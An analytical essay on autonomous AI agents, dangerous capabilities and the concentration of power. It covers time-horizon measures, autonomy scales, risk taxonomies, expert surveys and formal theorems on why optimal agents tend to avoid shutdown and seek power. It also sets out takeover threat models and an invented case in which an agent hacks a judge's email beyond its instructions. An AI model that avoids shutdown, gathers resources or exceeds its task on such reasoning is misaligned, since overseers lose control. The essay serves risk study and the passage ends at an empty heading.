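# Autonomous AI, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power

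## The terms and the argument

An AI agent is a computer program, built around an AI model, that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps without a human approving each one. It might search the web, write and run code, or send messages. Companies began to market such agents at the end of 2024, and as of late 2026, some complete work that would take a skilled person days. People have two main worries about them. One is that systems working with little supervision could gain capabilities that could cause mass harm. The other is that those capabilities would concentrate economic, political or military power in a few people, or in the AI systems themselves. The two worries often appear as a single argument, but it has several steps, and some could be false even if others are true.

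Autonomous operation means work that an AI system does with no human directing or checking it along the way, or with only rare checks. Suppose a small building firm uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. Under close supervision, the agent drafts each payment and the bookkeeper reads it before she releases the money. Under occasional supervision, the agent pays everything below £500 and the bookkeeper looks through a list of payments on Fridays. With no supervision, the agent pays bills, disputes them and switches to cheaper suppliers, and nobody looks until the accountant closes the year. The task is the same in all three cases, but a mistake or a forged invoice can be caught before payment in the first, go unnoticed for a week in the second, and go unnoticed for most of a year in the third.

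A dangerous capability is a skill that raises a system's potential for mass harm. Examples include cyber-attack, weapons development, political strategy and self-replication, in which a system sets up and sustains running copies of itself without human help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds deception to the list and points out that such skills come from the same progress that makes AI useful. For example, a system that writes better code may also be able to write the code that copies it elsewhere.

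Power centralisation, which many authors call power concentration, is the movement of economic, political or military power to a small group or to AI systems. It differs from loss of control. The Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control in September 2026 as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. News coverage often uses the phrase more broadly, for any case in which an agent breaks its rules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 such incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, but this does not mean that humans were unable to stop 11 systems a day.

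### How much work a system can do alone

The best-known measure here is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes it for models going back to 2019 in a running series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives a model a large set of tasks that people have also done, then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time the people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the curve is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Task length is measured in human working time, so a twelve-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people twelve hours, which the model may finish much sooner.

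*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the progression: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). This affects supervision because forty hours of work comes back to a human 600 times when it is done in four-minute pieces, but only three or four times when it is done in twelve-hour pieces. People no longer have to check more often than that, though they still can.

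The recent values are rough. METR can only bound a model's ability if its task set includes tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6's twelve-hour estimate. The newsletter fasterplease reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026, the upper edge of the task set at that time. The human timings are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that correcting for them might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

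*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, extended METR's tests to tasks that would take people far longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finishes tasks that take a person about one work week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays figures from the news site The Information. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), was 131 days, or a little over four months, for models since 2023.

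Two qualifications matter for anyone deciding how much to hand over to these systems. First, Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon is measured at 50% reliability, and at 80% it falls to about 70 minutes. Second, most of the tasks behind the trend have checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness in judgment is only partly reassuring, because these systems improve fastest at checkable work, and that includes cyber-attack, where a break-in to a computer network either works or doesn't. Political strategy looks much more like the work at which they lag.

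### Scales of autonomy

The time horizon measures what a system can do alone. Researchers have proposed separate scales for how much its owner lets it do alone.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. They describe five levels, each named after the user's role. They work through the same example at every level, with the same model and tools: a user requests a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

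| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summaries while the user works | Plan and run the whole job |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes a share of the work | Edit the plan, take over any part |
| Consultant | Plans and does the work, asks for preferences | Comment, pause, request changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker, such as a login page | Supply a password, approve or refuse |
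| Observer | Delivers the finished report | Read the activity log, press an emergency off-switch |

Since the same model can sit in any row, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision and doesn't arrive automatically with capability. This is an important objection to any version of the argument that treats thin supervision as inevitable. But they also recognise that the rows can blur. A bored approver starts approving requests without checking them. They note that if an agent can earn money by itself once a user has clicked "yes", its risks are close to those of an agent that needs no click.

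*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale on how much the model controls the program, rather than on the user. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next level, the model picks between two paths. Above that, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and at the level after that, it decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, and the system alone has control.

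They argue that the risks to people increase as users cede more control, and that developers should therefore stop short of the top level. The reasoning is clearest for security. On the lower four levels, developers decide what code the agent can reach, so they can block its contact with third parties, for example. An agent that writes its own code can open routes that no developer foresaw and keep creating processes outside the guardrails people have set. As a cautionary case, the paper cites a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely indicated more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and only human cross-checks between warning systems exposed the error.

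Mitchell and colleagues gathered statements about agents from research, industry surveys, news and marketing, sorted them under fourteen values such as safety, privacy and efficiency, and judged how each fares as autonomy rises. They did not measure these effects. Several benefits, including efficiency, also rise with autonomy. They say they find no clear benefit in full autonomy, which is a stronger claim than their method can support. Feng and colleagues offer a possible exception, where the material is so complex that a user who steps in only adds errors. The definition of full autonomy that Mitchell and colleagues use, writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", is also a problem, because only the last three words distinguish it from what any coding agent routinely does. The false alarm of 1980 is good evidence for a human check on irreversible decisions, but weaker evidence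 about software that, for example, reformats spreadsheets.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that fully autonomous AI might help to solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that if anyone builds such general systems, humans should still keep some level of control.

### The argument in five steps

Risk to users is only part of the larger argument, which runs from delegation to a lasting change in who holds power.

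1. Delegation pays, so supervision thins. A person who checks every step gives back much of the time the agent saved, and rivals who check less move faster. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe competition between companies and between armies as a pressure to cede control to AI. In mid-October 2026 more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen, as the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, reports. Nobody can follow sixteen streams of work step by step.

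2. Unsupervised systems acquire dangerous capabilities, or people give them such capabilities. General training can produce the skill as a by-product. An owner can also hand over passwords, money or weapons. A more formal argument holds that systems with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources, because resources help with almost any goal.

3. These capabilities replace the human cooperation that power has needed. Governments have needed soldiers and clerks, and companies have needed staff, and all of these people can refuse, strike, leak or quit. A machine that does their work removes that brake. Warnings about AI-enabled coups, in which a few people seize a state with AI in place of human helpers, depend on this step.

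4. Whoever directs the systems gains power. If nobody really directs them, the systems gain it.

5. The result is hard to reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about surveillance and censorship that fix a concentration of power in place. People who want to undo it would need the very leverage, their labour and their obedience, that the machines have made unnecessary.

A chain of steps like this is less likely to hold than any single step in it. If each step had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), the whole chain would have a chance of about one in three. But its conclusion can be true even if one of the steps fails. A ruler who replaces conscripts with armed drones can centralise power while closely supervising every flight. Human cooperation is lost if the machines work independently of the many people whose consent used to count,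 even if they still depend on the person in charge.

The most visible dispute is over the capability premise behind the first two steps. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI does in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his view of how capable agents are. In October, OpenAI's agents completed on their own only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, which are far shorter than a work week. That figure had risen from 23% in March, though, so Naam's evidence is a stronger reason to push back the argument's dates than to reject the argument. His evidence also doesn't address the claims about power.

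### Three end states

"Power centralisation" covers outcomes that have little in common except that most people lose their say.

In one form of centralisation, AI systems hold power. This is loss of control on the largest scale, and it requires a failure of alignment, meaning that the systems don't reliably do what their legitimate operators intend. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had this outcome in mind when he asked AI developers, at a Hindustan Times conference in November 2026, how humans could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

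In another scenario, a small group holds power through AI systems that obey it. This requires no technical failure. Better control over the systems makes this outcome easier to reach, since a general who wants to replace his officers needs replacements he can rely on. An off-switch offers no protection if the wrong person controls it. Research that lowers the chance of an AI takeover may therefore do nothing to prevent a takeover by people, and could even make one easier, unless someone also settles whose orders the systems follow.

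Human influence could also fade without anyone seizing it. In this scenario, called gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people bit by bit in the economy, the state and culture. Each replacement looks sensible to whoever makes it, and there may be no one to blame and no obvious point at which to object.

These outcomes roughly match the causes by which Grey and Segerie sort AI risks: misaligned systems, deliberate misuse, and the systemic effects of many actors adopting AI at once. The match is weakest for power held by a small group. Grey and Segerie class power concentration as a systemic effect that can emerge without anyone intending it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under malicious use. Both can be right, since a company may come to dominate an economy through ordinary commercial success and only later have a leader who wants to use that position.

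## How published frameworks classify these risks: the MIT AI Risk Repository

Grey and Segerie file a danger under a different heading from the one Hendrycks and colleagues chose, and such differences are common. Researchers, governments and companies have published dozens of lists of AI risks, which often use one word for different dangers or different words for the same danger. "Privacy", as Slattery, Saeri and colleagues point out in *The AI risk repository* (2026), can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens. They address this problem with the AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, who copy risks from published frameworks and sort them under common headings. If those frameworks commonly connected dangerous capabilities with centralised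 power, the connection should be visible in the database.

### Building the database

In April 2024 the team began searching academic databases and preprint servers for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. This search, citation searches and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 records. Software that learned from the reviewers' choices moved the promising records to the front, so the reviewers stopped after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts have kept sending suggestions, and the team has accepted another 31, for a total of 74 frameworks.

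The first public version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries, according to *Repository Update* (2025) by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository. The count was 1,725 in the 2026 paper. Each entry is a category or subcategory in someone's list, not a separate danger, so a danger that appears in thirty lists can produce thirty entries or more.

The team sorted the entries by fitting them into an existing classification, rewriting the parts that didn't work, and repeating this until the headings were stable. For causes, they started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of the ways an AI system might become dangerous. For types of harm, they started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. Weidinger's six areas had no good place for failures of AI safety, so the team added a seventh. Dangerous capabilities are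 in that seventh area, while power centralisation is in one that descends from the original six. The separation of the two ideas in the repository may therefore result partly from the order in which the team built it.

### Two classifications, three definitions

The classification by cause sorts risks by actor, intent and timing. The actor is a human, an AI system, or "other", which covers interactions between the two and unclear cases. A result is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. The timing is before or after deployment. Coders attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before. Slattery and colleagues concede that the line between before and after deployment is too simple, since developers now release, monitor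 and retrain models in continuous cycles.

The classification by domain has seven areas: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and AI system safety. These areas contain 24 numbered subdomains, three of which are directly relevant to the argument linking autonomy to power.

Subdomain 6.1, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", covers AI concentrating power and resources in particular groups or organisations, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI systems. The definition includes the resulting unfair distribution of benefits and increased inequality.

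Subdomain 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals, covers systems that act against ethical standards or against human goals and values, especially those of their designers or users. Developers may cause this by accident. In reward hacking, for example, a system finds a way to score well in training without doing what the developers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

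Subdomain 7.2 covers dangerous capabilities, as defined above, whether a system develops them, gains access to them or receives them from people. The list includes cyber-attack, deception, self-replication, persuasion, AI development and situational awareness, meaning a system's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. The harm may result from malicious people, misaligned systems or system failures.

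The definition of 7.1 exists in two versions. In the 2026 paper, misaligned behaviour may "result in" an AI system using dangerous capabilities to seek power or copy itself. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's home page, the behaviour may "result from" the use of those capabilities. In the first version, a system has the wrong goals and then uses its capabilities to pursue them, whereas in the second, using the capabilities causes the misaligned behaviour. The difference is probably an editing slip, but anyone who cites the repository for a causal claim will need to check which version they have.

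The April 2025 version of the preprint *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives the most recent published shares for the three subdomains. The database then held 65 frameworks, of which 48% covered AI pursuing its own goals, 41% power centralisation and 25% dangerous capabilities. The share for dangerous capabilities looks low partly because coders put each entry in its single most relevant subdomain, and much of what people mean by a dangerous capability went into the separate subdomain for cyber-attacks and weapons, which 57% of the frameworks covered.

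These shares measure only how often authors raise a risk. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk was. Authors also read one another's lists, so forty mentions may reflect far fewer than forty independent judgements. A single reviewer coded each entry, and nobody outside the team has tested whether other people would sort the entries the same way.

### An official, some agents and a court

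An invented case shows how such a scheme classifies a chain of events. A court has blocked two of a minister's decrees. One of her officials tells a group of AI agents to weaken public trust in the judges, then doesn't check on them for a month. The agents write false stories and post them from thousands of fake accounts. One agent breaks into a judge's email to find embarrassing material, though the official never asked it to. Trust in the court collapses, parliament votes to let the minister appoint the court's judges, and her decrees go through.

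This case is hard to classify by cause. A human launched the smear campaign, but an AI system chose to break into the email account, so "human", "AI" or "other" could each be defended. The break-in was an expected result of the agent's pursuit of its goal, but the official didn't expect it, so whether it counts as intentional depends on whose goal is being considered. Only the timing is clear, because everything happened after deployment.

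The domains divide the story further.

| Part of the story | Subdomain |
|---|---|
| False stories from invented accounts | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale |
| The break-in to the judge's email | Cyber-attacks, weapons and mass harm |
| The official hands over the campaign and stops looking | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| An agent goes beyond what the official asked | AI pursuing its own goals |
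| The agents' skill at deception and political strategy | Dangerous capabilities |
| The minister controls the court | Power centralisation |
| No law or regulator got in the way | Governance failure |

If a framework listed this story as a single risk, a coder would have to choose one row, probably disinformation, and the count would omit the change in who controls the court. Even with all seven rows filled in, the table has no place for the parliamentary vote that turned propaganda into power. If parliament had refused, the minister would have gained nothing, even though the agents would have had the same capabilities. The closest clause, in 7.1, covers AI systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power for themselves. No matching clause covers a person who uses a system's capabilities to gain power, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture interactions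 between risks.

Power centralisation is also an imperfect label for what the minister did. Its definition ends with unfair benefits and inequality, which fits a company that takes most of the profit from AI better than a politician who captures a court. Entries on who might end up in charge are also spread across three of the seven domains. AI systems that hold power belong under 7.1, while a small group that holds power through obedient systems belongs under 6.1. A gradual loss of human influence could go under either loss of human agency or the devaluation of human effort.

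The MIT AI Risk Repository is a catalogue, and it can be useful without being a causal model, just as a list of diseases is useful to doctors without explaining how an infection leads to heart failure. The problem arises when people use it as a checklist, as Slattery and colleagues recommend to companies reviewing a new product, because a reviewer could consider all 24 subdomains one at a time and never ask how one might lead to another.

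In December 2025, the MIT AI Risk Initiative added *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) to the repository. The paper models the sequences that lead to six kinds of catastrophe, which include cyber-attack and both sudden and gradual loss of control, but not power centralisation.

### Other ways to divide the risks

The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, which predates the market for agents, sorts risks into four groups by the source of danger: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. People who use AI to entrench their power fall under malicious use, while AI systems that seek power fall under rogue AIs. This usefully distinguishes who gains the power, but it fits unintended concentration of power less well.

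*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) has thirteen categories, including "control" and "power". Control covers AI systems that act against human interests. Power covers the concentration of military, economic or political power in whoever possesses or controls AI. Because this definition includes political and military power, the captured court fits it better than it fits subdomain 6.1. But a case in which poor control over agents helps one faction gain power belongs to both categories.

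The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a review of the scientific evidence by an international panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). The report divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control has its own section under malfunctions. The sections under systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy, so concentration of power has no section of its own.

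Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, classifies the risks differently in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks what would worry a national security adviser if a country of geniuses appeared inside a data centre, with millions of inhabitants who think and work much faster than people do. The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own, which he calls autonomy risks. They might follow orders and help a terrorist (misuse for destruction) or a dictator or company (misuse for seizing power). Even if they did none of this, they might put much of the population out of work, or change the world so quickly that it became unstable.

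The same capabilities underlie every heading, and the headings differ mainly in who directs those capabilities and for what purpose. Amodei's classification therefore comes closer than the others to the missing step. In his section on seizing power, he lists autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice as the means. He argues that they would work because they replace human helpers, who can refuse, which is the third step of the argument from delegation to lasting power.

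Amodei's categories also overlap. He puts the concentration of wealth under economic disruption, separate from the section on seizing power, although he worries that great wealth in few hands would buy political influence. He is also an interested party, because he runs one of the companies that would control such a data centre, and he lists AI companies among the actors to worry about. His essay offers reasons and scenarios, but little that would let a reader estimate how likely each scenario is.

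### How severe experts think the risks are

The best source for estimates is a survey that uses the repository's 24 subdomains. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

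Each expert distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions. The experts did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

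| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (7.2) | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation (6.1) | 3.47 | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) | Below 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |

Dangerous capabilities tied for first in mean severity with competitive dynamics (the race between developers or states) and with weapons and cyber-attacks. Power centralisation came fourth, and AI pursuing its own goals fell outside the top five. These positions mean very little, because the gap between first and fourth is 0.02 on a five-point scale and the 95% intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap widely (16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation). The ranking also depends on the measure, since AI pursuing its own goals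 has a lower mean severity than power centralisation but nearly the same chance of catastrophe.

Another reason to distrust the order is that experts gave these estimates only for risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about. A different group of 34 to 163 experts therefore rated each risk, and people who study a danger tend to be the ones who worry about it. A separate question avoids this problem because it asked everyone to name the three risks that concerned them most, out of all 24. Power centralisation came second with 23.5%, so concern about it isn't confined to specialists. Weapons and cyber-attacks led with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%.

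It is harder to establish which outcomes the experts had in mind. For democratic norms, the catastrophic level included authoritarian lock-in, meaning a regime that nobody can remove. A financial loss of just over $100 billion also counted as catastrophic, although it is hardly comparable, a mismatch that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The definition of power centralisation also includes unfair distribution of benefits, so some participants may have pictured a dictatorship and others a few very rich companies. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of an AI-backed dictatorship by 2030.

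The absolute numbers are probably too high. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey, and those who worry about AI had more reason to take part. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with a proven record do. Their results broadly agreed with estimates on forecasting platforms, but only to within a factor of ten.

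Comparing the two scenarios may be more informative, because the same biases affect both. With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. For power centralisation, it fell by about two fifths, from 18% to 11%. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because those who develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The experts also assigned most responsibility for reducing AI risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, which for power centralisation means relying on the organisations with most to gain from it. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, and each expert may have imagined different policies.

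The experts rated each risk separately. Nobody asked them how much more likely power centralisation would become if dangerous capabilities spread, so high scores for both are not evidence of a link between them.

### What laws and companies cover

Governments have written little about power centralisation compared with other AI risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model rate about 1,000 governance documents against the 24 subdomains. The documents came from AGORA, a collection run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. The five subdomains that the fewest documents covered were power centralisation, AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work and environmental harm. Security weaknesses, governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy and transparency got the most coverage.

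Most of these documents are American, in English and at the proposal stage, so they reveal little about EU or Chinese law. The language model also tended to find coverage that wasn't there when a document used governance vocabulary. That makes the high score for governance failure doubtful, but it can't easily explain the low score for power centralisation. A better objection is that competition law, election law and constitutions restrain concentrated power without mentioning AI, so a collection of AI documents would miss them. But the people who wrote those laws could assume that companies and officials would need many people's help.

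Large companies say even less about these risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and looked for any statement that recognised one of the 24 risks as real or relevant. A language model made the initial classifications, and people checked every one.

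Of the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination and 35 acknowledged weapons and cyber-attacks. Four acknowledged dangerous capabilities and two acknowledged AI pursuing its own goals. No company, either in this group or in the random sample, acknowledged power centralisation. Across all the risks, the experts' severity ratings were uncorrelated with the companies' acknowledgements. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but two acknowledged AI pursuing its own goals, the risk closest to their own work.

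The study measures what companies say in public, which may differ from what they do. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely tied it to a particular risk. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, are missing because their shares weren't publicly traded. Saeri and colleagues observe that companies mostly report risks that could cost them money, which would explain the silence on power. A cyber-attack is such a risk, but a company that gained a commanding position through AI would be more likely to report that as an achievement.

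## Gathering resources unaided: the power-seeking argument and the self-replication tests

An expert can rate a dangerous capability as severe without believing that any AI system would use it unprompted. But the second step of the argument from delegation to lasting power relies partly on the claim that unsupervised systems would gather money, computing power and access, because these help with almost any task. To do so, a system would need both a reason to gather resources and the ability to do it. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated since at least 2008 whether systems would have such a reason, and researchers have tested their ability since 2023.

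### From conjecture to theorem

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that capable AI systems with very different goals would share certain instrumental ones, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. A thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, illustrates it with a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The machine might turn the whole planet, including the people on it, into computer hardware. It could do this without any hostility towards people, simply because more hardware would improve its chance of finding a proof.

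Critics, among them the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, replied that such fears project human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined whether the conclusion depends on human drives. They used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. When γ is near 0, only the agent's next step counts, and when it is near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

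Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *R* is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution 𝒟, and *V\** is the largest total discounted reward that an agent can collect from *s* onwards under *R*. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, and 𝔼 averages over all the draws. A state therefore has high power if an agent that starts there can do well on average across the goals it might have.

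Suppose a warehouse robot can turn left, into a cupboard where it stays switched off for good, or right, to a junction with three corridors. Each corridor leads to a different job, and a robot that starts a job never leaves it. The cupboard and the three jobs are the four end states, and each is independently assigned a random reward between 0 and 1.

A robot that cares about the long run ignores the one step it spends at the junction and heads for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie behind the junction, so turning right is best three times in four. The formula for power gives 1/2 for the cupboard, the average of one random reward, and 3/4 for the junction, the average of the highest of three. The 3/4 happens to match the three-in-four chance because the rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and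 1. Turning right therefore counts as seeking power, although the robot has no desire for power as such.

With γ near 0, the robot compares only the cupboard and the junction, and turns right half the time. The tendency therefore depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that AI companies now train models to pursue goals over long periods, which would make them look further ahead. The comparison is imperfect, because a model can work through a long task without optimising any long-run reward.

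The theorem doesn't need random rewards, because we can instead take any fixed set of rewards and shuffle which state gets which. Four different rewards can be assigned to the robot's four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward lies behind the junction. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the two meet certain conditions about overlap, then at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single end state, while staying in operation leaves many others within reach, so for most shuffles an optimal long-run agent avoids shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, their example, running into a ghost is usually a mistake even if arbitrary rewards replace the game's score, because the player can reach thousands of outcomes by staying alive.

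### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of a disaster in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which a theorem about ideal agents does not do. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. His argument has six premises about the years to 2070, and he gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

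| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (over $1 trillion of damage, for example) | 65% |
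| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These numbers are one person's judgements, and changing them can change the result a lot. Doubling the probability of the third premise to 80%, for example, doubles the total. The numbers are mainly useful for helping people find out where they disagree. Two readers may reject the conclusion for different reasons, one because she expects alignment to be manageable and the other because he expects people to contain the damage.

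Carlsmith's third premise concerns systems that developers would choose to build and sell, so, unlike the robot example, it doesn't depend on random goals. This makes the premise harder to dismiss or support mathematically.

### What the theorems leave out

The warehouse robot takes a job without making anyone worse off, so an agent can keep its options open without disempowering others. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems fail to support the larger fear of disempowerment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, writing that they don't yet understand formally when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents. They conjecture, but have not proved, that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. This is plausible where resources are scarce, because a server that one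 agent occupies is unavailable to others.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow reached a similarly limited result by a different route, asking what perfectly rational agents would do if their basic desires were random. He found that they would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and give them more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases he did find support a prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. In practice, having more choices later often means having more money or computing power, but an argument for resource-seeking on those grounds depends on facts about the world as well as on rationality.

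Another objection is that trained models are not optimal agents. Turner and colleagues admit that their results cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally. A sequel, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* (2022), largely removes the restriction to optimal policies. It extends the result to any procedure that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing its settings. This includes every procedure that chooses by the expected value of outcomes, even if it doesn't choose the best one. A robot that settles for a good job when a better one is available would still avoid the cupboard under most settings.

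The theorems' main weakness is that they count all shuffles of the rewards equally, while developers don't choose a system's goal at random. Developers try to train systems that stop when people tell them to, which in the robot's case means putting a high reward on the cupboard whenever someone asks for it. That is one of the six shuffles out of 24 in which turning left is best, but the theorem doesn't show how likely developers are to hit one of the six. Turner and colleagues answer that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorems don't establish. The theorems do give a reason not to assume that a system will accept shutdown merely because nobody gave it a wish to survive. Researchers have to observe trained models to find out whether training produces that acceptance.

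### What trained systems have done

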